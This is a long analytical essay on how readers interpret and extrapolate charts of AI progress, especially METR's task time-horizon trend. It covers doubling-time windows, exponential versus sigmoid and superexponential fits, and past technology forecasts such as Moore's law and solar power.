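The best score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are simple for people, rose from 32% to 88% in about three months with o3, the model after o1. But the high-scoring version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1, a difference that the chart's logarithmic axis showed as three steps to the right. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3.

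Ord estimated that the cost of a given performance was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate a thousandfold reduction takes five years, so what readers saw as three months of progress was a preview of what would be affordable around 2030. Ord guessed that it would become affordable sooner, and costs did fall much faster than he had estimated. In June 2025, he added that the price of the same performance on these puzzles had dropped about 50-fold since the first results from o1's preview version, some nine months earlier. His objection to the chart still holds, because readers can't judge when an ability will be cheap enough to use unless they notice how quickly cost rises along the horizontal axis.

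### How people continue a line

Knowing how people extend a chart's data themselves helps us judge what a drawn trendline adds.

Readers start from a quick impression of the whole graph. *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics* reports on 3,943 people who judged whether the points on a noisy graph went up or down. They were less accurate when the slope was shallow or the points were scattered, but extra points didn't slow them down. This suggests they took in the overall shape without checking each point.

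When people forecast, they tend to flatten the trend. In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) asked online participants to act as a company's adviser. Each participant saw a graph of 50 past sales figures and clicked where they thought the next eight would be. People usually placed their forecasts below a rising trend and above a falling one, but when the trend was shallow or already slowing down, they made it steeper.

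Harvey and Reimers concluded that people have learned from experience how fast things usually grow, and adjust what they see toward that rate. An older explanation, that people start from the last point and don't move far enough away from it, can't account for the trends they made steeper. People's forecasts also drifted toward the average of all the trends they had seen in the experiment, but that can't fully explain the flattening, which also appeared when each person saw only one series.

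This habit of expecting growth to slow is often sensible. Animal populations, tumors and new technologies tend to grow quickly at first and then level off. In tests on collections of 1,001 and 3,003 real data series, forecasters found that flattening the trend made longer-range statistical forecasts more accurate. A person who expects less from AI than METR's line implies may therefore be applying a rule that works well elsewhere. Whether it works for AI depends on whether the trend continues, which a later section discusses.

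The other trends people see in the same session can influence their forecasts, which could matter on social media. Someone whose feed is full of steep AI charts may come to see steep growth as normal and flatten their forecast less when they see the next chart. Harvey and Reimers tested this influence with sales figures over a few minutes, so applying it to months of reading about AI is a guess.

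Forecasts also depend on whether a chart uses bars, lines or points. In *Bars, lines and points*, Reimers and Harvey (2022) found in four experiments with more than 4,000 people that forecasts were lower from bar charts than from line graphs or separate points. In *The influence of graphical format on judgmental forecasting accuracy*, Theocharis, Smith and Harvey (2019) used series with no trend, where the best forecast was the average. People's forecasts were too close to the last point, and more so when a line joined the points. METR plots separate dots, so readers should be less likely to focus on the newest model than if a line joined the dots.

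Very little research tests how a drawn trendline affects readers. Reimers and Harvey found few studies of how a graph's format affects forecasts, and the formats they discuss are bars, lines, points and shaded areas. In the closest study they describe, Correll and Heer (2017) asked people to fit a line to 100 data points by eye. People placed the line lower when the area under the data was shaded. But they fitted the line themselves, whereas readers of an AI chart see one that someone else has fitted and extended.

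A drawn trendline probably raises readers' forecasts of AI progress. Most people would extend a steep trend at a shallower slope on their own, but a line drawn to 2028 or 2030 shows them the trend continuing at its full slope. The line could also make the projection look as solid as the measurements, especially if both parts have the same color and thickness. However, some readers may distrust a line that runs far beyond the last dot. An experiment could test this by showing groups the same dots with no line, a line that stops at the last dot, or a line that continues past it, then asking each group when AI will reach a given level.

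The range of a log axis could also matter, since it changes how steep the line looks, and people treat steep and shallow trends differently. But Hutzler and colleagues found that volunteers made much the same forecasts from a log chart that ended at 1,000 as from one that ended at 10,000, where the line was less steep.

### What helps readers

Short lessons help some readers more than others. After the first test, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed the students two slides. For the log chart, the slides explained that each main label was ten times the one before, and why the smaller marks between them were unevenly spaced. The students then answered the same questions using a chart with more labels and gridlines.

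| Question | Axis | Students | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many cases on day 6? | Log | Computer science | 35% | 89% |
| How many cases on day 6? | Log | Languages | 50% | 58% |
| In which period did cases rise more? | Log | Computer science | 42% | 96% |
| In which period did cases rise more? | Log | Languages | 42% | 73% |
| Which country's course will the curve follow? | Linear | Both groups | 61% | 93% |

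The computer science students did no better than the others at first, but they learned more from the slides. No group answered twice without a lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look or the extra labels. The researchers also suggest that the slides may have worked mainly by making students slow down and pay attention.

A lesson can correct how people read a log chart without correcting the impression it gives them. Ryan and Evers showed some participants 1 minute and 45 seconds of a Vox video about log scales, while others watched a painter describe a landscape. The Vox clip reduced but didn't remove the log chart's effect on ratings of growth and danger. In another of their studies, only 43% of people could identify the main feature of a log graph even after an explanation.

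A written warning can reduce exponential growth bias without a graph. Lammers and colleagues gave some people three sentences warning that many wrongly imagine cases rising at a constant pace, when cases were doubling every three days. Compared with people who hadn't read the warning, those who had read it guessed recent case numbers closer to the true curve and supported social distancing more.

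Working through the growth in steps raised people's estimates. In the third study by Lammers and colleagues, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the number for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who estimated only day 15.

A chart of AI progress could use the same method by printing the values its line implies. If the time horizon starts at one work week in November 2026 and doubles every seven months, it reaches two weeks in June 2027, four in January 2028 and eight in August 2028. Readers could then judge whether each doubling is believable without having to work out the values from the slope.

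Researchers disagree about which axis to use. Romano and colleagues recommend a linear axis for the general public, at least by default. In an earlier version of their paper, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, Ryan and Evers advise using log charts only when necessary, with an explanation and a linear chart of the same data whenever possible. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues would choose the axis to suit the question, using a linear axis for reading amounts and a log axis for making predictions.

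The last approach fits AI charts best. People mostly use these charts to predict, which favors a log axis, but they also need the amounts, so each dot should be labeled with its value. Romano's team considered testing both versions shown together, which sounds like a good compromise, but suspected that people would rely on the linear one.

Drawing the uncertainty on the chart might also help, since people are poor at estimating it themselves. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) asked 350 business students to forecast 18 series and give a range for each forecast. The students didn't widen their ranges enough when the data were noisier. A reader looking at scattered dots is therefore likely to be too sure where the next one will fall, unless the chart shows a range.

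However, none of the pandemic experiments tested error bars or shaded bands, which look different on the two axes. The error bar for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of about 12. The part above the estimate is eight times as long as the part below it on a linear axis, but only about twice as long on a log axis, so the possibility that the model is far better than the estimate takes up much less of the chart.

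## How much do the chosen period, data points and curve change the date a chart implies?

To read a date off METR's chart, someone has to choose a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time, D. The wait is then

wait = D × log₂(target ÷ start)

A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would have to grow 50-fold to reach 2,000 hours, roughly what a full-time employee works in a year. That takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings.

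| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's headline of March 2025 | 39 months | Early 2030 |
| 4 months | Roughly METR's trend since 2023 | 23 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 3.6 months | Reports of the November 2026 update | 20 months | Summer 2028 |

On that date, a model would have an even chance of finishing a software task that takes a person a year. This is a narrower milestone than AGI, and METR has no tasks that long to test it with.

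An error in the starting horizon shifts the implied date by a fixed amount. If the true horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, the date is one doubling time later. Getting the doubling time wrong changes the whole wait proportionally, so the date shifts more when the target is further away.

The date also depends on the target. Tasks that take a working month (167 hours) are only two doublings away, or 7 to 14 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% pushes the date back. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task length at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If the same gap holds for the newest models, the date for year-long tasks at 80% success is one to two years later than in the table.

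### How solid is the starting value?

The 40 hours is a conversion of "about a work week", the phrase Faisal used, citing the technology publication The Information. That could mean anything from 30 to 60 hours, a range of one doubling. METR's older tasks can't narrow that range, because METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on them unreliable.

The uncertainty in a single data point can change the implied date by more than two years. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 3.6 doublings. If the doubling time is seven months, a trend that starts from the bottom of that interval in February 2026 reaches 2,000 hours in early 2031, and one that starts from the top reaches it in December 2028. With a four-month doubling time, starting from the bottom also gives December 2028, and starting from the top gives September 2027.

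The interval is this wide because few tasks were still hard enough to test the model. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so the point where its curve crossed 50% depended on a handful of results.

The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the set, but not for choices about how to analyze them. In its March 2026 note, METR reran the calculation with other defensible analysis choices. The last two columns of this table convert the resulting horizons into months of delay.

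| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Delay at a 7-month doubling time | Delay at a 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | None | None |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | 3 months | 2 months |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 5 months | 3 months |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes | 5 months | 3 months |
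| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes | 8 months | 5 months |

Counting the short tasks as successes improves Claude Opus 4.6's results but shortens its horizon, because its occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve.

Leaving out the public tasks removes all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates between 0% and 50%, while its successor's were between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. Leaving out the public tasks changed most other models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%.

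The correction for task lengths accounts for errors in measuring them. METR estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The largest values in any noisy list are more likely than the rest to be overestimates, so METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is shaky, and METR could not rule out anything from no reduction in the horizon to a 60% reduction.

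Errors like these also make the trend line steeper. METR found that noise in the task lengths had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would lower the newest points and barely change the older ones. On March 3, 2026, METR fixed a mistake that had the same effect on the line. A penalty term in its code had made every model's curve too flat, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 14.5 hours to 12.

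An error that all the models share doesn't change the slope, but it can still move the date. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which moves the date when they reach 2,000 hours by more than eight months if the doubling time is seven months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in the reanalysis, which moves the date by less than four months. The doubling time is more robust than the horizons, but a forecast needs both. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, so most of their width comes from other sources.

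### How the fitting window sets the slope

In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave three doubling times for METR's time-horizon measure in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025): about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the whole record. Greenblatt had thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by then, but they had not. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

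METR's own estimates vary as much. Using its January 2026 tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, less than half its estimate for the whole period since 2019. The table applies three doubling times from each source to the same increase, from 40 hours to 2,000.

| Source and window | Doubling time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, whole record | 210 days | 39 months | February 2030 |
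| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 34 months | September 2029 |
| Greenblatt, January to August 2025 | 135 days | 25 months | December 2028 |
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 36 months | November 2029 |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 24 months | November 2028 |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 16 months | April 2028 |

The dates in METR's three rows differ by 19 months, even though all three rows come from one chart on one day. Short windows are also more sensitive to the choice of tasks. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would move the date four months later.

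Each dot has more influence on the trend when the window is short. If eight models come out three months apart and their horizons double exactly every six months, doubling the last model's horizon and refitting the line shortens the doubling time to 5.1 months. The same change shortens it to 3.8 months if the window holds only the last four models, and to 5.7 months if it holds 16. The newest dot affects the slope most, while dots in the middle of the window barely affect it, and the newest dot on METR's chart is usually the least certain.

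The past year offers a rough test of the three windows. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. A year of growth from there would bring the frontier to 19 hours at the rate since 2019, 37 hours at the rate since 2023, and 91 hours at the rate since 2024. The reported figure for November 2026 was about 40 hours, so the rate since 2023 came closest, though METR had changed its tasks between the two measurements.

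In January, Cotra expected AI's time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, slightly above the long-run trend. In March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised that forecast to over 100 hours on similar tasks, if METR could measure that at all.

### The compute trend of 2018

An earlier chart also showed a steep slope over a short period. In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*, which plotted the computing power used in the largest AI training runs since 2012. That computing power had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition program, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program.

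Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year. If that rate had continued until xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest training run would have used about 170 million times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas Grok 4 used a few thousand times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, some of whom founded Epoch AI, collected data on a larger set of 123 systems. They found a doubling time of about six months since 2010, and about ten months for a separate group of very large models that began to appear in late 2015. Epoch AI's current figure for notable models is still about six months.

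Amodei and Hernandez counted correctly, but they had few systems to work with, and the highest point came at the end of the period, where it most affected the fitted line. The period was also unusual. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics cards, and five years later laboratories were using large clusters of specialized chips. A developer can go from two chips to thousands only once, and after that, more growth means buying more hardware each time.

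### When is a recent window cherry-picking?

Anyone who tries many windows and reports the steepest will find an acceleration even in steady data, because some run of points will always lie above the trend line by chance. A writer in late 2026 can also mislead readers by quoting a doubling time of seven months without mentioning that every recent window gives a much shorter one.

Fitting a trend only to recent data is easier to defend when there is a reason for the starting date other than the slope it produces. For AI, the usual reason is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. The choice is also easier to defend if the faster trend predicts data that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI tested this by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and comparing how well each predicted the held-out results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three measures: the Epoch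 Capabilities Index, METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Epoch AI linked the acceleration to reasoning models.

All three rely on problems with checkable answers, the kind developers can most easily use for training. Training aimed at such problems could raise all three faster than it raises ability at other work, so they are not independent evidence.

Even a real change may be a one-time jump rather than a steeper slope. If one model family is much better than the last, a single trendline drawn through the jump will be steeper than the growth on either side of it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew a METR graph of Anthropic's models on a capability index to see how much the framing mattered. One version had no trendlines, another showed only public models, and another showed only Opus models.

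The result dprkay found most natural was a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay agreed that it didn't fit. But a reader shown only one line would not think of a jump. Outsiders had to work from the chart because METR could share almost none of the underlying data.

A faster slope can also be temporary. Developers have recently scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its scores. It used a small share of training compute and is now moving toward the amount used for pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text. During this catch-up, ability can grow faster than the growth in total compute would account for. Afterward, compute for the two stages must grow together. If the horizon keeps doubling every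 3.6 months until November 2027 and then returns to doubling every seven months, it would reach 2,000 hours in March 2029, about eight months later than if the fast pace continued and a year earlier than if it had never begun.

### Exponential or sigmoid?

Drawing a straight line on METR's chart assumes exponential growth. METR justifies this assumption mainly by how well it fits the data. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fit much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The exponential explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

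METR rejected the sigmoid for another reason. It had seen no sign of slowing, and data from the early part of a sigmoid can't show where the top is. The formula makes this plain:

h(t) = L / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/D))

L is the ceiling, D is the early doubling time, and m is the date of the inflection point, when the curve stops steepening on a linear scale. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the curve is almost exactly L × 2^((t − m)/D). Doubling L and moving m later by one doubling time leaves that expression unchanged. So curves that level off at 2,000 hours, at 4,000 hours or not at all can look the same in the early years.

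At 40 hours, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 2,000 hours is only 2% below the matching exponential. That gap is far too small to see when a single data point may be off by a factor of two, yet the curves imply completely different dates. When the exponential reaches 2,000 hours, the sigmoid is only at 1,000, and it never reaches 2,000.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a slowdown was already visible. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and found an inflection point on June 6, 2025. The average squared error was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

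That comparison favors the sigmoid because it measures errors in minutes. Missing a 170-minute horizon by 20% adds 1,156 to the total of squared errors, while missing a five-minute horizon by the same percentage adds 1. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the last few AI models. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that their curves have more parameters to adjust.

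Later measurements have come in above the curve's ceiling. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is around June 2025. METR's record horizons around then were about an hour and a half for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling must be somewhere near three and a half hours. In December 2025, two months before the paper appeared, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, though the interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, as is every reanalysis of that model in METR's March note.

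Ge and colleagues also built a model in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic abilities and its reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for basic abilities, just after the first reasoning model, and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecasts were similar to those of METR's exponential up to early July 2026, then leveled off while the exponential kept climbing. By November, the reported frontier was about a work week, well above even METR's long-run line.

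The two-part model's forecast failed, but that doesn't refute the idea behind it. If progress comes from a series of technologies that each mature, their multiplied effects can look exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving. Ge and colleagues proved that with a fixed number of technologies, all improving at the same rate, growth slows as each one matures and stops after the last. Under this model, extending METR's line assumes that another breakthrough will arrive in time. Ge and colleagues presented their curve as a reason to distrust confident forecasts, and said continued exponential growth was also plausible. The curve's quick failure illustrates METR's point that early data can't locate a ceiling.

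### Superexponential fits

Recent doubling times have been getting shorter, which makes some people draw a curve that bends upward even on a log scale. A simple version multiplies the doubling time by a constant, q, after each doubling. The wait for n doublings is then

wait = D × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

When q is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how long three curves with the same initial slope take to rise from 40 hours to 2,000 hours.

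| Each doubling takes | Wait, starting from 3.6 months | Wait, starting from 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 16 months | 31 months |
| The same time | 20 months | 39 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 26 months | 50 months |

The curve matters less than the starting doubling time over fewer than six doublings, but it matters more over longer periods. When q is 0.9, even an infinite number of doublings takes only ten times as long as the first one, so a curve that starts from a doubling time of 3.6 months reaches an infinite horizon in November 2029. No real quantity can keep growing that way, so a superexponential fit must break down at some point. Its date for a distant milestone also depends heavily on q, which a few recent data points determine.

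Early results have fallen short of the best-known curve of this type, the superexponential line in AI 2027. In August 2025, a commenter called β-redex replied to tdo's post about GPT-5 that the line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the line and doubted that any model that year would close the gap. None came near it, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was still at about 1 hour 10 minutes.

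That line was too high, but growth did speed up. METR's finding that an exponential fit better than a hyperbolic curve covers only models up to March 2025, and Epoch AI's later tests favor some kind of acceleration. Either a curve that keeps bending upward or a straight line that became steeper in 2024 and then stayed straight could explain this, and the data so far make it hard to tell which is right. The first two rows of the table show that choosing between them changes the projected date for reaching 2,000 hours by four to eight months.

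### Bends that come from the axis

The line could also bend because an hour of human work isn't always equally difficult. Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. They also estimated a separate ability score for each model.

Allowing for that flat stretch changed the horizons of the models in that range, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and moved some of them outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new and old methods gave nearly the same horizons. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. After rescaling, the ability scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, so METR's line may track ability better than it tracks actual working time.

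That is reassuring about the past, but the older tasks only go up to about 30 hours, and the climb from 40 hours to 2,000 lies beyond that range. Nguyen and Fithian saw no reason why the relationship between how long a task takes and how hard it is should stay the same there. If difficulty levels off again as tasks get longer, horizons could rise sharply with only modest gains in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, the same gains would add fewer hours, and the line would flatten even though the models were improving as fast as before.

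Cotra has given a reason to expect the first. A one-hour task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a months-long project usually consists of shorter pieces that a team can work on in parallel. If that were fully true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces. The target would then be 80 hours instead of 2,000, which is one doubling from 40 hours. At the rates in the first table, that doubling would arrive between March and June 2027, or later if "consistently" means much more than half the time.

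Cotra thought splitting a long project into separate pieces probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing six months of work so that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would put many year-long projects much lower on the task-length axis.

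## Is it sound to trust a straight line on a log plot?

Every date in the previous section depends on the trend continuing. The best-known argument that it will continue is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and wrote that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

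For that to be reasonable, four things have to be true:

- The trend has held over many orders of magnitude.
- People who expected it to break have been wrong.
- Whatever drives the trend is still growing.
- The quantity on the axis stands for the ability he predicts.

Aschenbrenner wrote that models had improved steadily with scale over more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute. As an example of failed pessimism, he cited forecasts about MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which GPT-3 scored about 5% in 2021. That August, professional forecasters predicted what the best score would be in June 2022. The actual score was 50%, above the top of their range.

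Such examples are weaker evidence than they look, because for any trend that is still going, every prediction that it would have ended by now was wrong. They do show that expert doubt was a poor guide in this field.

Aschenbrenner also claimed less than his critics sometimes suggest. He called AGI by 2027 plausible, wrote that "the error bars are large", and described ways progress could stall.

### Counting orders of magnitude

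Aschenbrenner adds up orders of magnitude, which he calls "counting the OOMs". A computer ten times as large adds one order of magnitude, and so does a training method that gets the same result from a tenth of the compute. Because the two factors multiply, the sum of their orders of magnitude is the growth in effective compute.

| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019 to 2023 | Forecast from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
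|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

By his comparison, the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4 took models from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-school student. Another increase of about the same size should therefore produce an equally large jump in ability.

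Aschenbrenner then added "unhobbling", which the graph leaves out. This means removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it reason in writing before it answers or giving it tools. He cited an Epoch AI survey in which such techniques typically improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 30 times as much compute. He expected them to turn chatbots into agents that could work on a project for weeks.

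His best guess of five orders of magnitude is higher than his own trendlines imply. He estimated that compute and algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year. Together that makes four orders of magnitude in four years, a 10,000-fold increase rather than a 100,000-fold one. Counting from 2022, when OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4, would add the missing year. Otherwise, the trendlines would have to get steeper for the forecast to come true.

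### Older straight lines

People have made this kind of argument about computers for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts that the doubling time then lengthened to two years. Growth was still exponential, but someone who assumed in 1975 that annual doubling would continue until 2015 would have overestimated the number of components about a millionfold.

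Moore's law has predicted well over short periods. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to processor data from 1970 to 2014. All the data from the next four years fell within the range they had predicted.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew a longer chart, showing how much calculation a fixed sum of money could buy since about 1900, through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. As each technology reached its limits, another took over. The investor Steve Jurvetson later published a version covering 120 years, and *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) cites both men's charts as precedents for exponential progress in spaceflight. The charts are good evidence that a trend can outlast the technology that started it. But Kurzweil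 chose computing after it had already improved for most of a century, so we can't use the charts to estimate how often a young trend lasts that long.

Solar power is a favorite example of experts forecasting less accurately than they would have by extending a straight line. Scott Alexander's May 2026 blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, shows forecasts of solar installations from successive editions of the World Energy Outlook. Each forecast predicted that growth was about to level off, but it continued each time.

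But extending a straight line can also produce a bad forecast. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) extended the trend in solar energy and projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. An optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. By 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, according to the energy research group Ember, and electricity is only part of energy use. The trendline was much too fast, though the agency's scenario now looks much too slow.

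### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts have turned out

The forecast for physical compute is the simplest to check. Aschenbrenner put GPT-4's training at 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ operations. At the forecast rate of half an order of magnitude a year from March 2023, that range would grow to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.9 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶, falls within it.

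AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, from the autumn of 2025, found that none of the trendline predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay looked particularly wrong. The reviewer thought GPT-4.5, a larger base model, had been underwhelming, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was at least as big a leap as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. On that view, most of the gain had come from unhobbling, the part of the forecast that Aschenbrenner had not plotted. The reviewer wasn't sure whether that would vindicate him.

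I count it partly in his favor, since he predicted that models would improve by thinking for longer, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later.

 The graph on which he asked readers to rely still did less of the predicting than its central place in the essay suggests.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) checked the essay against evidence up to May 2026 and found that most of its technical and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on track. When Aschenbrenner wrote the essay, the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science. He expected models to master the test within a generation or two, and by May 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 94.3%. He was also early to identify electricity as the main limit on American data centers.

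The political forecasts did much worse. He had expected the US government to absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028, with trillions of dollars from Congress, and to tighten its controls on chip exports. By May 2026 the government had loosened the controls and there was no such project, though some of these deadlines are still ahead.

The difference makes sense, because political decisions have no trendline to extend. But counting each success separately on a scorecard overstates the evidence, because spending on chips, demand for power and the size of training runs all rise together when companies invest more in AI. These successes support his claim that the drivers would keep growing, but they are much weaker evidence on whether that growth will produce an AI researcher by the end of 2027.

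### What the records of other technologies show

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six formulas predict the costs of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. The researchers fitted each formula to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. The formula they call Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, gives a straight line on a log plot. It forecast almost as well as the best of the six.

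The errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead. Using data through 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond worked out why errors grow in this way. They treat progress as a random walk with drift:

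y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average change per year (the drift) and n is a random shock. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so shocks accumulate and the best forecast starts from the latest value rather than from the fitted line. A line fitted in the usual way assumes instead that a technology that gets ahead of the trend will fall back to it.

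If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of yearly changes in the data and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which would add up even if we knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from getting the drift wrong, an error that repeats every year. The fraction in the middle accounts for estimating K from the same data. This table gives the square root of the formula, in multiples of K.

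| Years ahead | 5 years of data | 7 years | 15 years | 33 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

METR's chart covers a little over seven years. With that much data, uncertainty about the drift (the average growth rate) adds only about a seventh to the squared error that future shocks cause in a one-year forecast. In forecasts more than about seven years ahead, it adds more squared error than the shocks do.

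With a shorter record of only three yearly changes, about what a window starting in 2023 provides, the formula gives no finite answer. Measuring models more often would help to estimate K but would hardly improve the estimate of the drift, which in this model depends only on the first and last values and the time between them.

Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies improve less steadily, with K roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement. If AI time horizons behaved the same way, a forecast based on seven years of data would typically miss the date by about one year when looking one year ahead, two years when looking three years ahead, and nearly five when looking ten years ahead. Good and bad years tended to cluster in their data, which made actual squared errors about twice what the simple formula gives. The same clustering in AI would make each of these misses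 about 40% larger. METR's points have followed their line closely, so the shocks may be smaller in AI.

In these tests, longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond could test well. This is a reason to be wary of fitting only the newest models, even though METR's trend since 2023 did better over the past year than the trend from its full record.

The comparison with AI is limited because these researchers studied costs, while METR measures ability. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 of their 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start could not have known which technologies to leave out, so the results make young trends look somewhat more reliable than they are.

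### "Every exponential ends"

Nothing can grow exponentially forever. Alexander accepts this and gives the air speed record as an example. Several generations of engines improved until each reached its limits. Eventually nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation, and the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometers an hour.

He replies that we can know a trend must end without knowing when. Besides the solar forecasts, he points to the United Nations, which kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off while they kept falling, and to the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. The review of extrapolation methods describes a similar result for six energy technologies, where both experts and statistical models tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

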